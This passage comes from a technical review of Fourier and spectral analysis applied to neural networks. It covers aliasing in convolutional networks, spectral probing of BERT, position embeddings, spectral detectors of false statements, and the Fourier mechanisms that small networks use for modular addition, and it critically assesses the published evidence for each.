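Let h = 1, −1, −1, 1, which is the earlier example 3, 1, 1, 3 without its mean. Its spectrum H is 0, 2 + 2i, 0, 2 − 2i. The first and last values of h are positive, so s = 1, 0, 0, 1 and S is 2, 1 + i, 0, 1 − i. The formula gives G(0) = 2 and G(1) = 1 + i, which match the spectrum of the actual output 1, 0, 0, 1. ReLU has halved the amplitude of the wave and raised the mean from 0 to ½.

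The formula is exact for any input, but using it requires calculating h at every point to find where h is positive, so the input's power spectrum is still not enough to predict the output's power spectrum.

Subel and colleagues used the formula to study transfer learning, in which one takes a network trained on one kind of data and retrains part of it on a small amount of another kind. They retrained single layers of their eleven-layer network with a tenth of the original amount of data, for three pairs of flows:

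- **Case 1:** from turbulence that dies away to turbulence that a steady force keeps going.
- **Case 2:** to a flow with a Reynolds number 100 times as high, which has finer eddies.
- **Case 3:** from a flow driven at small scales to one driven at large scales.

Layer 2 was the best single layer to retrain in every case. To find out why, the team computed the spectra in layers 2 and 10 before and after ReLU, for the original network and for networks with layer 2 or layer 10 retrained. In all three cases, retraining substantially changed the spectra even before ReLU was applied. ReLU contributed significantly to the change only in Case 1.

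Retraining substantially changed only a few of the 4,096 kernels in a layer. In layer 2, nearly all of the most-changed kernels went from almost inactive to clear low-pass filters, which a network needs when the large scales of its target change. In layer 10, the most-changed kernels became more complicated filters, some of them high-pass. One new low-pass kernel in layer 2 changed a feature map in layer 10 only at wavenumbers up to about 20, and the spectra before and after that layer's ReLU were practically the same. The exception in Case 1 was a more complex kernel in layer 2 that affected the signs of the values entering ReLU.

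The comparison supports a limited claim: in two of the three cases, the linear part of a layer accounts for most of the change that retraining made to its spectrum. It doesn't show that ReLU has little effect on the network, for several reasons:

- The values entering ReLU in layer 10 have already passed through nine earlier ReLU layers. Comparing the spectra on either side of the last one measures only the effect of that one.
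- If ReLU distorts the spectrum in the same way before and after retraining, the distortion does not appear as a change.
- The published spectra of whole layers are averages over 64 channels and omit the phases, so ReLU could have altered individual maps in ways that the averages hide.
- The flows repeat at the edges of a square and have power at every scale. Photographs have edges and objects, and most classifiers also shrink their feature maps along the way.

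Subel and colleagues say their findings are probably specific to these flows, this architecture and this task, so anyone who wants to explain another network by its kernels should first repeat the comparison on that network.

The kernels in the turbulence network also can separate scales only to a limited extent, because each has only 5 × 5 weights. For example, an average over five neighbours has a gain of 0.98 for a wave of 3 cycles over 128 points and 0.78 for a wave of 10 cycles. A kernel that looks like a low-pass filter in the plots may therefore let through many intermediate scales.

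*Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to a nine-layer network for a simulated ocean with two layers of water. Some of the simulated flows had round eddies with no preferred direction, and others had long parallel jets. In every case the kernels in layer 2 fell into three groups: low-pass filters, high-pass filters and Gabor filters, which respond to short patches of stripes. The filter types therefore did not show which flow the network had learned. If networks learn the same filter types for very different data, finding those types is weak evidence that a network has learned the physics of its data.

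Darman and colleagues took a network trained on one flow and gave it data from another. The spectra of its activations were too weak from the early layers onwards, and so was the spectrum of its output. Retraining layer 2 with 2% or 10% of the usual data raised the spectra in the later layers and brought the output spectrum closer to the correct one. Many of the retrained kernels kept their strongest frequency but responded more strongly to it, while others moved to lower frequencies.

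Retraining reduces the output error, so some improvement in the output's spectrum was expected. The finding about where the mismatch began is more useful. However, Darman and colleagues tracked the spectra after ReLU, so they can't tell how much of the mismatch came from the filters and how much from changes in the points where ReLU is active. They also described each kernel only by its strongest frequency, although some kernels had several peaks.

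### Aliasing from activation functions

An activation function can create frequencies too high for the feature map to hold. For example, squaring a continuous wave of 6 cycles gives a constant ½ plus a wave of 12 cycles, but 16 samples can hold at most 8 cycles. If the original wave is sampled at 16 points and each sample is squared, the 12-cycle wave appears as a wave of 16 − 12 = 4 cycles, which the continuous square does not contain. The squared samples repeat the pattern 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5.

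The false wave also moves incorrectly. If the input moves by half a sample, the squares become 0.15, 0.15, 0.85, 0.85. A genuine four-cycle wave moving with the input would give 0.85, 0.85, 0.15, 0.15, so the false wave has the opposite sign. Moving the input by a whole sample causes no such error, because it only reorders the values the function acts on. An activation function is therefore shift-invariant for whole samples but not for fractions of a sample.

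Most image classifiers shrink their feature maps. A layer that keeps every second value turns a one-pixel shift into a half-sample shift in the smaller map. Discarding values also causes aliasing if the map contains frequencies too high for the smaller grid to represent. For example, the stripes 1, −1, 1, −1 become the constant 1, 1. A low-pass filter before this step prevents this aliasing, but not the aliasing caused by activation functions.

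To remedy the aliasing that activation functions cause, a network can upsample the feature map to a finer grid, apply the function there, filter out the frequencies that the original grid can't represent, and return to the original grid. According to *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023), Karras and colleagues used this method in StyleGAN3, a 2021 image generator. They found that aliasing in such networks separates fine texture from the larger structure of a picture, which is a problem for smooth video because the texture should move with the objects.

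Upsampling can remove aliasing completely for a polynomial, but not for ReLU. Suppose the original grid has N samples, so it holds frequencies up to N/2. A polynomial of degree d can raise the highest frequency to dN/2. On a grid that is U times finer, a frequency f above the limit appears at UN − f, so the lowest false wave is at UN − dN/2. The final filter removes everything above N/2, and the false waves do no harm as long as

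UN − dN/2 ≥ N/2, which means U ≥ (d + 1)/2.

A squaring function therefore needs a grid 1.5 times as fine. ReLU produces infinitely many harmonics, so some always fold back into the range the filter keeps. The table shows the amplitude of the false four-cycle wave after filtering, for the input above.

| Upsampling | Squaring | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 times | 0 | 0.029 |
| 4 times | 0 | 0.009 |

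Doubling the resolution removes nearly 90% of ReLU's false wave here. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, explain more generally why moderate upsampling works well. For normally distributed values, a degree-four polynomial approximates ReLU with a mean squared error below 1%, and they prove that the aliasing error is at most twice the approximation error. But an unusual input with very strong high frequencies can still cause a large error relative to the signal's low-frequency part.

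### What alias-free networks gain and lose

Michaeli and colleagues rebuilt ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, so that no layer causes harmful aliasing. They replaced its activation function with a quadratic polynomial with learned coefficients, and surrounded it with upsampling and filtering. They also filtered the feature maps before shrinking them and changed the normalisation layers, which had divided each pixel by its own standard deviation, a nonlinear operation that also causes aliasing.

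They compared the result with the original and with an earlier method, adaptive polyphase sampling, in which the values a layer keeps when it shrinks a map depend on the image. The middle columns show how often the predicted class stayed the same after a random shift. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every position on a grid of half-pixel shifts.

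| Network | Test accuracy | Same class, whole-pixel shift | Same class, half-pixel shift | Accuracy over all half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 73.7% |
| Adaptive sampling | 82.1% | 99.998% | 93.2% | 79.7% |
| Alias-free | 81.0% | 100% | 100% | 81.0% |

Adaptive sampling handles whole-pixel shifts almost perfectly but does little for half-pixel shifts, because it doesn't remove the aliasing. The alias-free network gives the same answer in both cases. Its feature maps also move almost exactly with the input, while those of the other two networks differ by more than 50% in every layer after a half-pixel shift.

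Replacing the activation function with the polynomial raised the consistency for half-pixel shifts only from 92.0% to 92.7%. Filtering and the other changes raised it to 97.0%, and the last step, upsampling around the polynomial, brought it to 100%. Michaeli and colleagues did not test upsampling around the original activation function in this comparison, so we don't know how close the StyleGAN3 remedy would have come. The practical difference could be small, since twofold upsampling removes most of ReLU's false wave, but only the polynomial offers a guarantee.

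Providing the guarantee lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, which the team attributes mainly to the new normalisation layers. Training took 418 hours instead of 84, and classifying an image took nearly seven times as long. The team expects more efficient code to reduce the slowdown, because Karras and colleagues sped up their training about tenfold by combining the steps of their activation function.

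The guarantee also assumes ideal interpolation between pixels and circular shifts, where whatever leaves one side of the picture enters on the other. When a real camera moves, new scenery comes into view. In a test that moved the cropping window over a larger photograph, the alias-free network was still the most robust for shifts of two pixels or more, but its advantage over ConvNeXt was at most 2.9 percentage points.

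### Aliasing and adversarial attacks

An attacker could exploit aliasing by adding a faint high-frequency pattern that people hardly notice but that becomes a coarse pattern inside the network. For example, the stripes 1, −1, 1, −1 become 1, 1 when a layer keeps every second value, starting with the first. To test whether reducing aliasing protects a network, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba added blurring and upsampling around the layers that cause it. They also shifted the values entering each ReLU so that at least 60% of them pass through.

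The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The attack adjusts the image in 20 steps and may change each pixel by no more than a fixed limit. The columns list these limits from smallest to largest.

| Network | No attack | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 11.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| One blur at the input | 90.8 | 29.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
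| Reduced aliasing | 87.4 | 61.7 | 25.7 | 5.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.6 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 42.1 |

Reducing aliasing made networks trained without adversarial examples much more robust to weak attacks, but most of the benefit disappeared against stronger ones. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, by 18 percentage points on TinyImagenet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. Adding the anti-aliasing changes to adversarial training improved robustness to attacks limited by the total size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. At the largest such limit on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 22% to 38%.

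These results do not isolate aliasing as the cause. Blurring inside the network weakens high-frequency attacks whether or not they would have caused aliasing. The network with a single blur at the input is a partial control for this, and its much lower accuracy suggests that blurring the image alone is not enough. But the shifted ReLU also lets more values pass unchanged, which makes each layer more nearly linear. For ResNet-50, blurring and upsampling gave clearly less protection without the shifted ReLU than with it.

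Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, found evidence against a large role for aliasing. They compared the spectra before and after each of the seven points where ResNet34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, shrinks its feature maps. They counted a frequency as aliased if a strong component had folded onto it from a higher frequency. About half of the frequencies were aliased. The proportion was almost the same for images the network classified correctly as for those it misclassified, and it rose only slightly under attack.

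Aliasing need not destroy information in a network with many channels. Suppose two waves with the same phase and amplitudes A and B fold onto the same frequency. If one channel's kernel has gains of 1 and 0.5 for the two waves, and another's has gains of 0.5 and 1, the channels contain A + 0.5B and 0.5A + B. A later layer can recover A and B from these two sums. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that networks use redundancy between channels in a similar way. They trained a small residual network to distinguish 400 combinations of horizontal and vertical frequency. It reached 99.2% accuracy although more than half of its internal frequencies were aliased. When they made the task harder by adding noise, more channels helped but more layers did not.

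Their count of aliased frequencies can't rule out that attacks exploit aliasing, because an attack could change the values at already aliased frequencies without changing the count. The count also covers only aliasing from shrinking the feature maps, not aliasing from activation functions.

The spectra of the attacks suggest that aliasing is at most part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an ordinary network spread their power across all frequencies, so they contain far more high-frequency power than photographs do. Attacks on an adversarially trained network had most of their power at low frequencies, as photographs do. Single waves at most frequencies also fooled the ordinary network easily, so Yin and colleagues expect an attacker restricted to low frequencies to succeed too. The network that Michaeli and colleagues built would allow a cleaner test, because it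 removes aliasing instead of only reducing it, but their experiments used only image shifts as attacks.

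## Language models: spectra along the token sequence and across layers

A unit in a language model has one activation for every token, so its activations along a text form an ordered list. Researchers have filtered these lists to find out what information the slow and fast changes contain. A common way of encoding word order also uses waves along the text. Other researchers have applied spectral methods to the graph of attention weights or to the sequence of layers.

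These methods support claims of different strength. A spectrum may predict something, such as a text's topic or whether a statement is false. It may explain how the model computes a result. Researchers may also use it to test causation by changing particular frequencies inside the model and measuring the effect on its output.

### Slow and fast activations along a text

In *Language Through a Prism*, Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words. They took the DCT of each of its 768 units' activations along the token sequence, set the coefficients outside one frequency band to zero, and transformed the result back. They then trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a label from the filtered activations of one token at a time. The table shows their five bands for inputs of 512 tokens.

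| Band | DCT indices | Intended scale | Published period (tokens) | Correct period (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–1 | Document | 256 or more | 1,024 or more |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | Paragraph | 32–256 | 128–512 |
| Mid | 9–33 | Sentence | 8–32 | 31–114 |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | Clause | 2–8 | 8–30 |
| High | 130–511 | Word | 1–2 | 2–8 |

Tamkin and colleagues published periods that are too short by a factor of four because they calculated them as N/(2k) instead of 2N/k, as Jha and colleagues later did for their hotel review. The mistake affects only the scales that the bands are supposed to represent, not the filters or the accuracies.

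The probes had three tasks. The high band was best for identifying a word's part of speech, the mid band for classifying an utterance in a conversation (as an apology, for example), and the low band for identifying the topic of a newsgroup post. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) independently reproduced the part-of-speech and topic results in *Spectral Probing*. For parts of speech, the high band gave an accuracy of 90.7%, compared with 95.8% without a filter. For topics, the low band gave 71.2%, compared with 41.3% unfiltered.

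The large gain on topics can be explained without assuming that BERT has slowly varying activations. The low band contains little more than a unit's average over the text, so the filter gives every token information from all the others. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 or −1 at random for each token, with a 55% chance of 1 in posts about space and 45% in posts about cars. A single token identifies the topic 55% of the time, but the average over 400 tokens identifies it about 98% of the time, even though the activations have a flat spectrum apart from the mean. Applying the same filter to BERT's input embeddings, which contain no context, would show how much of the gain comes from averaging alone.

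Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also replaced the fixed bands with a learned filter, which multiplies each DCT coefficient by a weight between 0 and 1 and is trained together with the probe. With this filter, the probe scored 95.9% on parts of speech and 72.1% on topics. The part-of-speech filter mostly kept high frequencies but also some low ones, probably because ambiguous words need context. They then trained filters for seven tasks in six languages, using a multilingual version of BERT. The filters improved results by at most 0.7 percentage points on tasks that label single words, but by 12.2 points on deciding whether one sentence follows from another and 10.1 on topics. For a given task, the filters for different languages overlapped by 94% to 98%, even for Japanese and English.

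In the NeurIPS reviews of *Language Through a Prism* (2020), one reviewer pointed out that the argument is partly circular. The evidence that BERT separates timescales is that the bands suit the tasks, which counts as evidence only if the tasks depend on those timescales. The reviewer also noted that the information might be separable only after rotating the activations, and not in single units. Another reviewer objected that BERT scored only 32% on topic classification, compared with 87% in other work. The gap arises at least partly because the probe classifies each token instead of the whole post.

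All these filters act after BERT has finished its computation, so they show what a probe can predict from each band, not which frequencies BERT depends on. Tamkin and colleagues came closer to a causal test with their "prism layer". They divided the final layer's units into five groups, restricted each group to one band, and continued training. For comparison, they gave an ordinary BERT the same extra training. The prism layer raised probe accuracy on topics from 32.2% to 51.0% and on utterances from 47.1% to 54.0%, but lowered it on parts of speech from 95.9% to 94.4%. It also improved predictions in the middle of a gap of 100 masked tokens, where only distant words could help, but a reviewer noticed that it predicted words outside the gap less well than the ordinary BERT. The experiment shows that forcing units to vary slowly makes a model rely more on distant context, but not that the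 original BERT organised its units this way.

*FourierSampler* (2026) complicates the link between low frequencies and large-scale meaning. It sorted the tokens of Wikipedia paragraphs by whether low or high frequencies dominated their activations. Conjunctions, prepositions and verbs tended towards low frequencies and nouns towards high ones, although nouns usually reveal the most about a topic. The link can still hold if each noun makes the activations jump while the average over many nouns indicates the topic.

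Another approach sets the frequencies through the text. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) used text in which sentences recur at one frequency and phrases at twice that frequency, and looked for units with peaks at either. The largest share of such units was 11% in Llama 2 but 4.5% in the newer Llama 3.1. The paper interprets the peaks as evidence that models encode syntax. But the phrase frequency is the second harmonic of the sentence frequency, so a unit that responds once per sentence can have peaks at both. A unit that responds only to verbs would also have a peak at the sentence frequency if each sentence had one verb in the same place.

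### Rotary position embedding

In attention, the model computes a query and a key for every token. The dot product of one token's query and another's key is a score that determines the attention weight between them. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), used in many language models, makes this score depend on the distance between the tokens.

RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a complex number. For a token at position a, it multiplies the mth pair of the query, Q_m, by e^(iω_m a), which rotates the pair by an angle proportional to the position. It does the same to the key K_m of a token at position b. The score is then the real part of

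sum over m of Q_m · K̄_m · e^(iω_m(a − b)),

where K̄_m is the complex conjugate of K_m. The positions appear only as the difference a − b, so the score is a sum of waves in the distance between the tokens. The model's designers fix the frequencies, and the contents of the two tokens determine the amplitudes and phases. In Llama-2 7B each attention head has 64 pairs, with periods from 6.3 to about 54,000 tokens.

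This formula gives the exact effect of distance on the score for a given query and key. It doesn't give the spectrum of a unit's activations along a text, because RoPE rotates only the queries and keys.

### Fourier Position Embedding

Models with RoPE often fail on texts longer than those in their training data, even though each of RoPE's waves repeats indefinitely. In *Fourier Position Embedding*, Hua, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attribute these failures to what they call spectrum damage, which they say has several sources.

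The first source is the linear layers, which create no new frequencies along the text but can combine waves that were previously in separate units. RoPE assigns a single frequency to each pair of coordinates, but after this mixing the information in a pair may vary at several frequencies. Hua and colleagues call this leakage. For example, a mixture of waves with periods of 8 and 12 tokens repeats only every 24 tokens.

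Activation functions add new frequencies, which Hua and colleagues call distortion. Their lemma states that applying any nonlinear function g to two waves gives

g(cos ω₁n + cos ω₂n) = sum over j and k of a_jk · cos((jω₁ + kω₂)n).

This follows because, with u = ω₁n and v = ω₂n, the function g(cos u + cos v) has period 2π in each variable and so has a Fourier series in both. As printed, the lemma restricts j and k to the natural numbers, which leaves out difference frequencies such as ω₁ − ω₂. The rule is correct if j and k can also be negative. It gives the frequencies that can appear but not their strengths.

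The last source is inside attention. If a wave's period is longer than the training texts, training never covers a full cycle. With training texts of 512 tokens, a wave with a period of 1,024 tokens rotates by less than 180 degrees, so longer texts produce angles that were absent from training. A wave with a period of 100 tokens completes five full cycles in the same texts, so longer texts produce no new angles for it.

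Fourier Position Embedding (FoPE) lets each pair of dimensions in RoPE represent several frequencies by adding waves with random initial amplitudes. It also sets to zero every frequency too low to complete a cycle within the training length, which makes the pairs with those frequencies independent of position.

Hua and colleagues trained models with 60 million, 180 million and 1.2 billion parameters on texts of 512 tokens. They compared FoPE with RoPE and with ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. In one test, the models had to retrieve a five-digit number hidden in meaningless text, with 1,000 trials at each length. The accuracy of the 1.2-billion-parameter RoPE model fell to zero at 1,024 tokens and stayed there. ALiBi's declined steadily with length, while FoPE's remained stable. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the next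 token poorly. On long texts, FoPE's perplexity was lower than RoPE's, and ALiBi's was slightly lower still. Nearby words are enough to predict most tokens in these texts, so ignoring distant ones raises ALiBi's perplexity very little.

They also fine-tuned SmolLM-1.7B, an existing model, on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. On TREC questions longer than 8,000 tokens, FoPE scored 51 and RoPE scored 36. On TriviaQA, FoPE was 3.2 points worse than RoPE below 4,000 tokens but 8.9 points better above 8,000. On SAMSum, a dialogue-summarising task, it was 9.5 points better even below 4,000 tokens, so not all of its advantage comes from handling unfamiliar lengths.

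### Whether spectrum damage is the cause

The evidence about incomplete cycles is the strongest, because Hua and colleagues changed the frequencies directly. They trained small models (20 million parameters) on sequences of 512 tokens, and in some models they moved each RoPE frequency to the nearest one that completes whole cycles. They also tried normalising the queries and keys to zero mean and unit variance. The table gives the loss (lower is better) at three text lengths.

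| Position embedding | 512 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 5.50 | 6.01 | 7.16 |
| RoPE, normalised | 5.46 | 5.56 | 6.66 |
| Whole cycles | 5.72 | 5.86 | 6.67 |
| Whole cycles, normalised | 5.69 | 5.89 | 6.81 |

Whole cycles raised the loss at the training length but lowered it on longer texts. Normalisation helped ordinary RoPE on longer texts but not the version with whole cycles, which supports the idea that the incomplete waves cause part of the problem.

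The evidence for damage from linear layers and activation functions is much weaker. In the main ablation, with models of 60 million parameters, adding waves and removing incomplete ones each helped, and doing both worked best. The added waves contributed more to performance on long texts, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that spectrum damage matters. But they choose the added frequencies from any distribution up to the Nyquist frequency, not from the sums and differences in their lemma, so the improvement doesn't show that the added waves correct damage from earlier layers. They also interpret the best amplitude setting, 0.3, as an estimate of the damage's strength, although they selected it by its effect on perplexity.

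Their direct check of the mechanism uses a single small layer with two frequencies. In that layer, attention scores with several frequencies per unit match the mixed signal better than RoPE's do. This confirms the algebra, but a trained language model might have little such mixing or might compensate for it. RoPE also rotates the queries and keys anew in every attention layer, so earlier layers can change the contents of the queries and keys but not RoPE's waves.

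The retrieval results have another possible explanation. With RoPE's usual base of 10,000, about 52% of the frequencies cannot complete a cycle in 512 tokens, so FoPE would make more than half of the pairs independent of position. Those pairs could match the hidden number equally well at any distance. The FoPE experiments test the causal effect of changing the position embedding, but not whether spectrum damage explains that effect. One could test that explanation by measuring how much mixing occurs in trained models and comparing waves at the predicted frequencies with equally strong waves at other frequencies.

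### Attention graphs and factual errors

Noël, whose graph spectra an earlier section introduced, uses three main measures to look for false statements. The energy ratio and the entropy come from the graph Fourier transform of the activations, while the Fiedler value depends only on the attention weights, which form the graph's edges:

- **High-frequency energy ratio:** the share of the activations' power on eigenvectors above a chosen cutoff.
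- **Spectral entropy:** −sum over m of p_m · log p_m, where p_m is the share of power on eigenvector m. It is high if the power is spread over many eigenvectors.
- **Fiedler value:** the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian. It is zero if the graph splits into separate parts.

If the upper two of the four eigenvectors count as high-frequency, the earlier activations 1, −1, 1, −1 have a high-frequency energy ratio of 85% on the chain but only 0.25% on the attention graph.

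In three versions of GPT-2, false statements such as "Two plus two equals seven" had a ratio of 0.20 to 0.22 in the final layer, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for true ones. Noël reports effect sizes above 1, but the plots show only three runs per group, and effects of this size would not be statistically significant with so few runs. Statements that were logically possible but factually wrong had nearly the same ratio as true ones.

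The detector in this study therefore used the Fiedler value instead of high-frequency energy. On 50 true and 30 false statements, it was correct 88.75% of the time (71 of 80). A detector based on perplexity scored 75%, and one modelled on SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers from the same model, scored 65%. Calling every statement true would score 62.5%. Noël optimised a separate threshold for each subject area and describes no separate data for doing so, which could have inflated the result. A detector that flags high values would also miss errors in some models, because the direction of the effect varies. Factual errors raised the final Fiedler value in the GPT-2 models but lowered it in Phi-3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, where it fell from 0.80 to 0.20.

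A follow-up, *Catching Contamination Before Generation* (Noël, 2025), again measured the high-frequency energy ratio, this time in Llama-3.2-1B on 118 statements, some following a short context that supported or contradicted them. In layers 2 to 5, the ratio was about 0.52 for supported statements and 0.05 for contradicted ones, which separated them perfectly. Without a context, the ratio did not distinguish true statements from false ones.

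These numbers conflict with others in the same paper, which gives the average difference for this model as −0.035, not −0.47. Contradictions lowered the ratio in this study, whereas logical errors raised it in GPT-2. Both results could be right, since the studies used different models, layers and definitions of the signal, but then a high ratio means different things in different setups. Supported statements may also repeat more words from the context than contradicted ones, which could affect the ratio. Testing contradictions that reuse the same words, such as "Yara does not live on the coast", would help control for this.

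The follow-up has the same author, so it is not an independent replication, and it does not compare its detector with others. Noël promised to release its code only after the paper's acceptance. At most, both studies show that the measures can predict errors on small sets of simple statements. Neither study changes the high-frequency energy inside a model to test whether that energy affects the answer.

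### Wavelets across layers

The wavelet study by Chakrabarti and colleagues follows one token through the layers of a model, comparing literal and metaphorical uses of the same word, such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". It reduces each layer to a single number by projecting onto the average difference between the two conditions. If z_j is the wavelet coefficient at scale j near a given layer, the share of energy at that scale is p_j = z_j² / (sum of all z²), and the conditional scale entropy is −sum over j of p_j · log p_j. Multiplying all the layers' updates by a constant does not change this entropy.

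With 25 sentence pairs, metaphors had higher entropy over a continuous range of early to middle layers in all five models, which had between 124 million and 20 billion parameters. The effect was small. In GPT-2 Medium, the average difference in the affected layers was 0.017, while the entropy was between 2.2 and 3.1. The standardised effect size peaked at about 0.34, and was about 0.17 for 200 pairs from ordinary texts. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.17 means the metaphor has the higher entropy in only 57% of pairs.

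The choice of direction weakens the evidence. Chakrabarti and colleagues calculated it from the same 25 pairs they tested, and their significance test, as described, does not recalculate it for each random reshuffling. When they applied this direction to the 200 new pairs, the effect appeared at positions 0 to 4 instead of 5 to 13. It appeared at positions 5 to 10 only when they calculated a new direction from the new pairs. The match they see as confirmation that the same layers are involved therefore depends on fitting the direction to the data being tested.

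They also compared simple and complex literal sentences in ten pairs and found no effect. In ten further sets, two metaphors with the same meaning differed from a literal sentence but not from each other. Their example compares "She is a lightning bolt" and "She is a speeding bullet" with "She is very fast". The metaphors end in nouns and the literal sentence ends in an adjective, so grammar could contribute to the difference.

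The entropy correlates with metaphor, but too weakly to classify single sentences reliably. It doesn't explain how a model interprets metaphors, partly because each layer has its own weights, so a wave across layers does not correspond to any repeated operation. Chakrabarti and colleagues propose testing causation in future work by suppressing particular scales and checking whether the model still processes metaphors correctly.

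## Arithmetic networks: Fourier features and how the nonlinear layer uses them

Researchers have used Fourier analysis to work out how small networks trained on arithmetic compute their answers, including what the ReLU layer contributes. The usual task is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For example, 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. The network has one output, or logit, for each possible answer c, and its answer is the c with the largest logit. The waves in this section run along the numbers, so their frequencies are value frequencies.

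### Addition as rotation

Numbers modulo p can be placed on a circle, with each number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number. Adding b turns the point by a further wb, and a full turn leads back to the start, just as counting to p leads back to 0. Modulo 7 with k = 1, each step is 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their angles add up to 462.9°, or 102.9° after subtracting a full turn. This is the angle of 2, which is the sum of 5 and 4 modulo 7.

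A network can pick an answer by scoring each c with cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and less for every other. In the example, 2 scores 1 and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62. With a larger p, one frequency separates the answers poorly. Modulo 59, whatever the value of k, some wrong answer scores 0.994. Networks therefore use several frequencies. With k = 12, 18, 21 and 22, the correct answer scores 4 in total and the best wrong answer 1.89, because an answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency scores much lower at another.

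Nanda and colleagues found a method of this kind, the "clock" algorithm, in the small transformer they describe in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*:

1. The embedding turns a into cos wa and sin wa, and b into cos wb and sin wb, for a few key frequencies.
2. The network multiplies these values to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, and sin(w(a + b)) in a similar way.
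3. The output layer computes cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc, which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues (2023) found a different method, the "pizza" algorithm, in transformers whose attention gives both numbers the same fixed weight:

1. The embedding is the same as in the clock algorithm.
2. Attention averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle w(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre.
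3. The ReLU layer doubles the midpoint's angle and keeps its distance.
4. The output layer scores each c by |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the midpoint is at 231.4°, at a distance of 0.90 from the center. Doubling the angle gives 102.9°, the position of 2. The sum 0 + 2 has the same answer, but its midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 51.4°. Doubling that angle also gives 102.9°. A linear layer couldn't map both midpoints to the same direction, because it turns opposite inputs into opposite outputs.

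The pizza algorithm is weak when the midpoint is close to the centre. For 6 + 3, which also equals 2, the distance is only 0.22, so the correct answer leads the runner-up by 0.08, compared with 0.34 for 5 + 4. Modulo 59, the distance can fall to 0.03, and the network has to rely on its other frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues described the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs, and Zhong and colleagues ran the layer on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but neither group explained how the layer turns its inputs into its outputs. Gromov (2023) gave a formula for networks that use squaring instead of ReLU, but his main evidence that trained networks follow this formula was that each neuron's weights are close to a single wave.

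### How ReLU doubles an angle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained the ReLU step. They trained a one-layer transformer with equal, fixed attention on addition modulo 59. Its ReLU layer has 512 neurons, and nearly all of them work mainly at one frequency. At that frequency, neuron i receives

cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ_i),

where φ_i is the neuron's phase. Its weight to output c is roughly proportional to cos(wc + 2φ_i), so the output phase is twice the input phase.

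The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is the same for all neurons of that frequency. If it is positive, it passes through ReLU as a multiplier. If it is negative, it has the same effect as a positive factor of the same size with every φ_i shifted by half a turn. This shifts 2φ_i by a full turn, so the output weights don't change. The output therefore depends only on the factor's size, which is why the pizza algorithm contains an absolute value.

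Without this factor, and with s = w(a + b)/2, the neurons contribute the sum over i of ReLU(cos(s + φ_i)) · cos(wc + 2φ_i). If their phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum is approximately proportional to

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ, from −π to π.

Let u = s + φ. The second factor becomes cos(2u + wc − 2s), a wave that completes two cycles in one turn. The first factor is ReLU(cos u), whose harmonics an earlier section derived. Over a full turn, the product of two waves with different whole-number frequencies averages to zero, so only the second harmonic of ReLU, with coefficient 2/(3π), contributes. The integral of cos 2u · cos(2u + wc − 2s) is π · cos(wc − 2s), and therefore

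integral = π · 2/(3π) · cos(2s − wc) = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The network gets the score it needs because ReLU creates a wave at twice the input frequency, the output weights select that wave, and the other harmonics cancel across neurons.

Five neurons are enough to illustrate this. Suppose their phases are 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, only three are active. The table compares their sum, multiplied by the spacing 2π/5, with the exact integral.

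| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five neurons | −0.17 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.64 | −0.65 |
| Integral | −0.15 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.42 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Yip and colleagues interpret the layer as performing numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's phase sets the rectangle's position, and the size of its weights sets the width.

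### Evidence for the integration account

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, a single frequency explained over 96% of the variance in the input to most neurons and over 98% in their output weights. At frequency 12, a straight line relating output phase to twice the input phase had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

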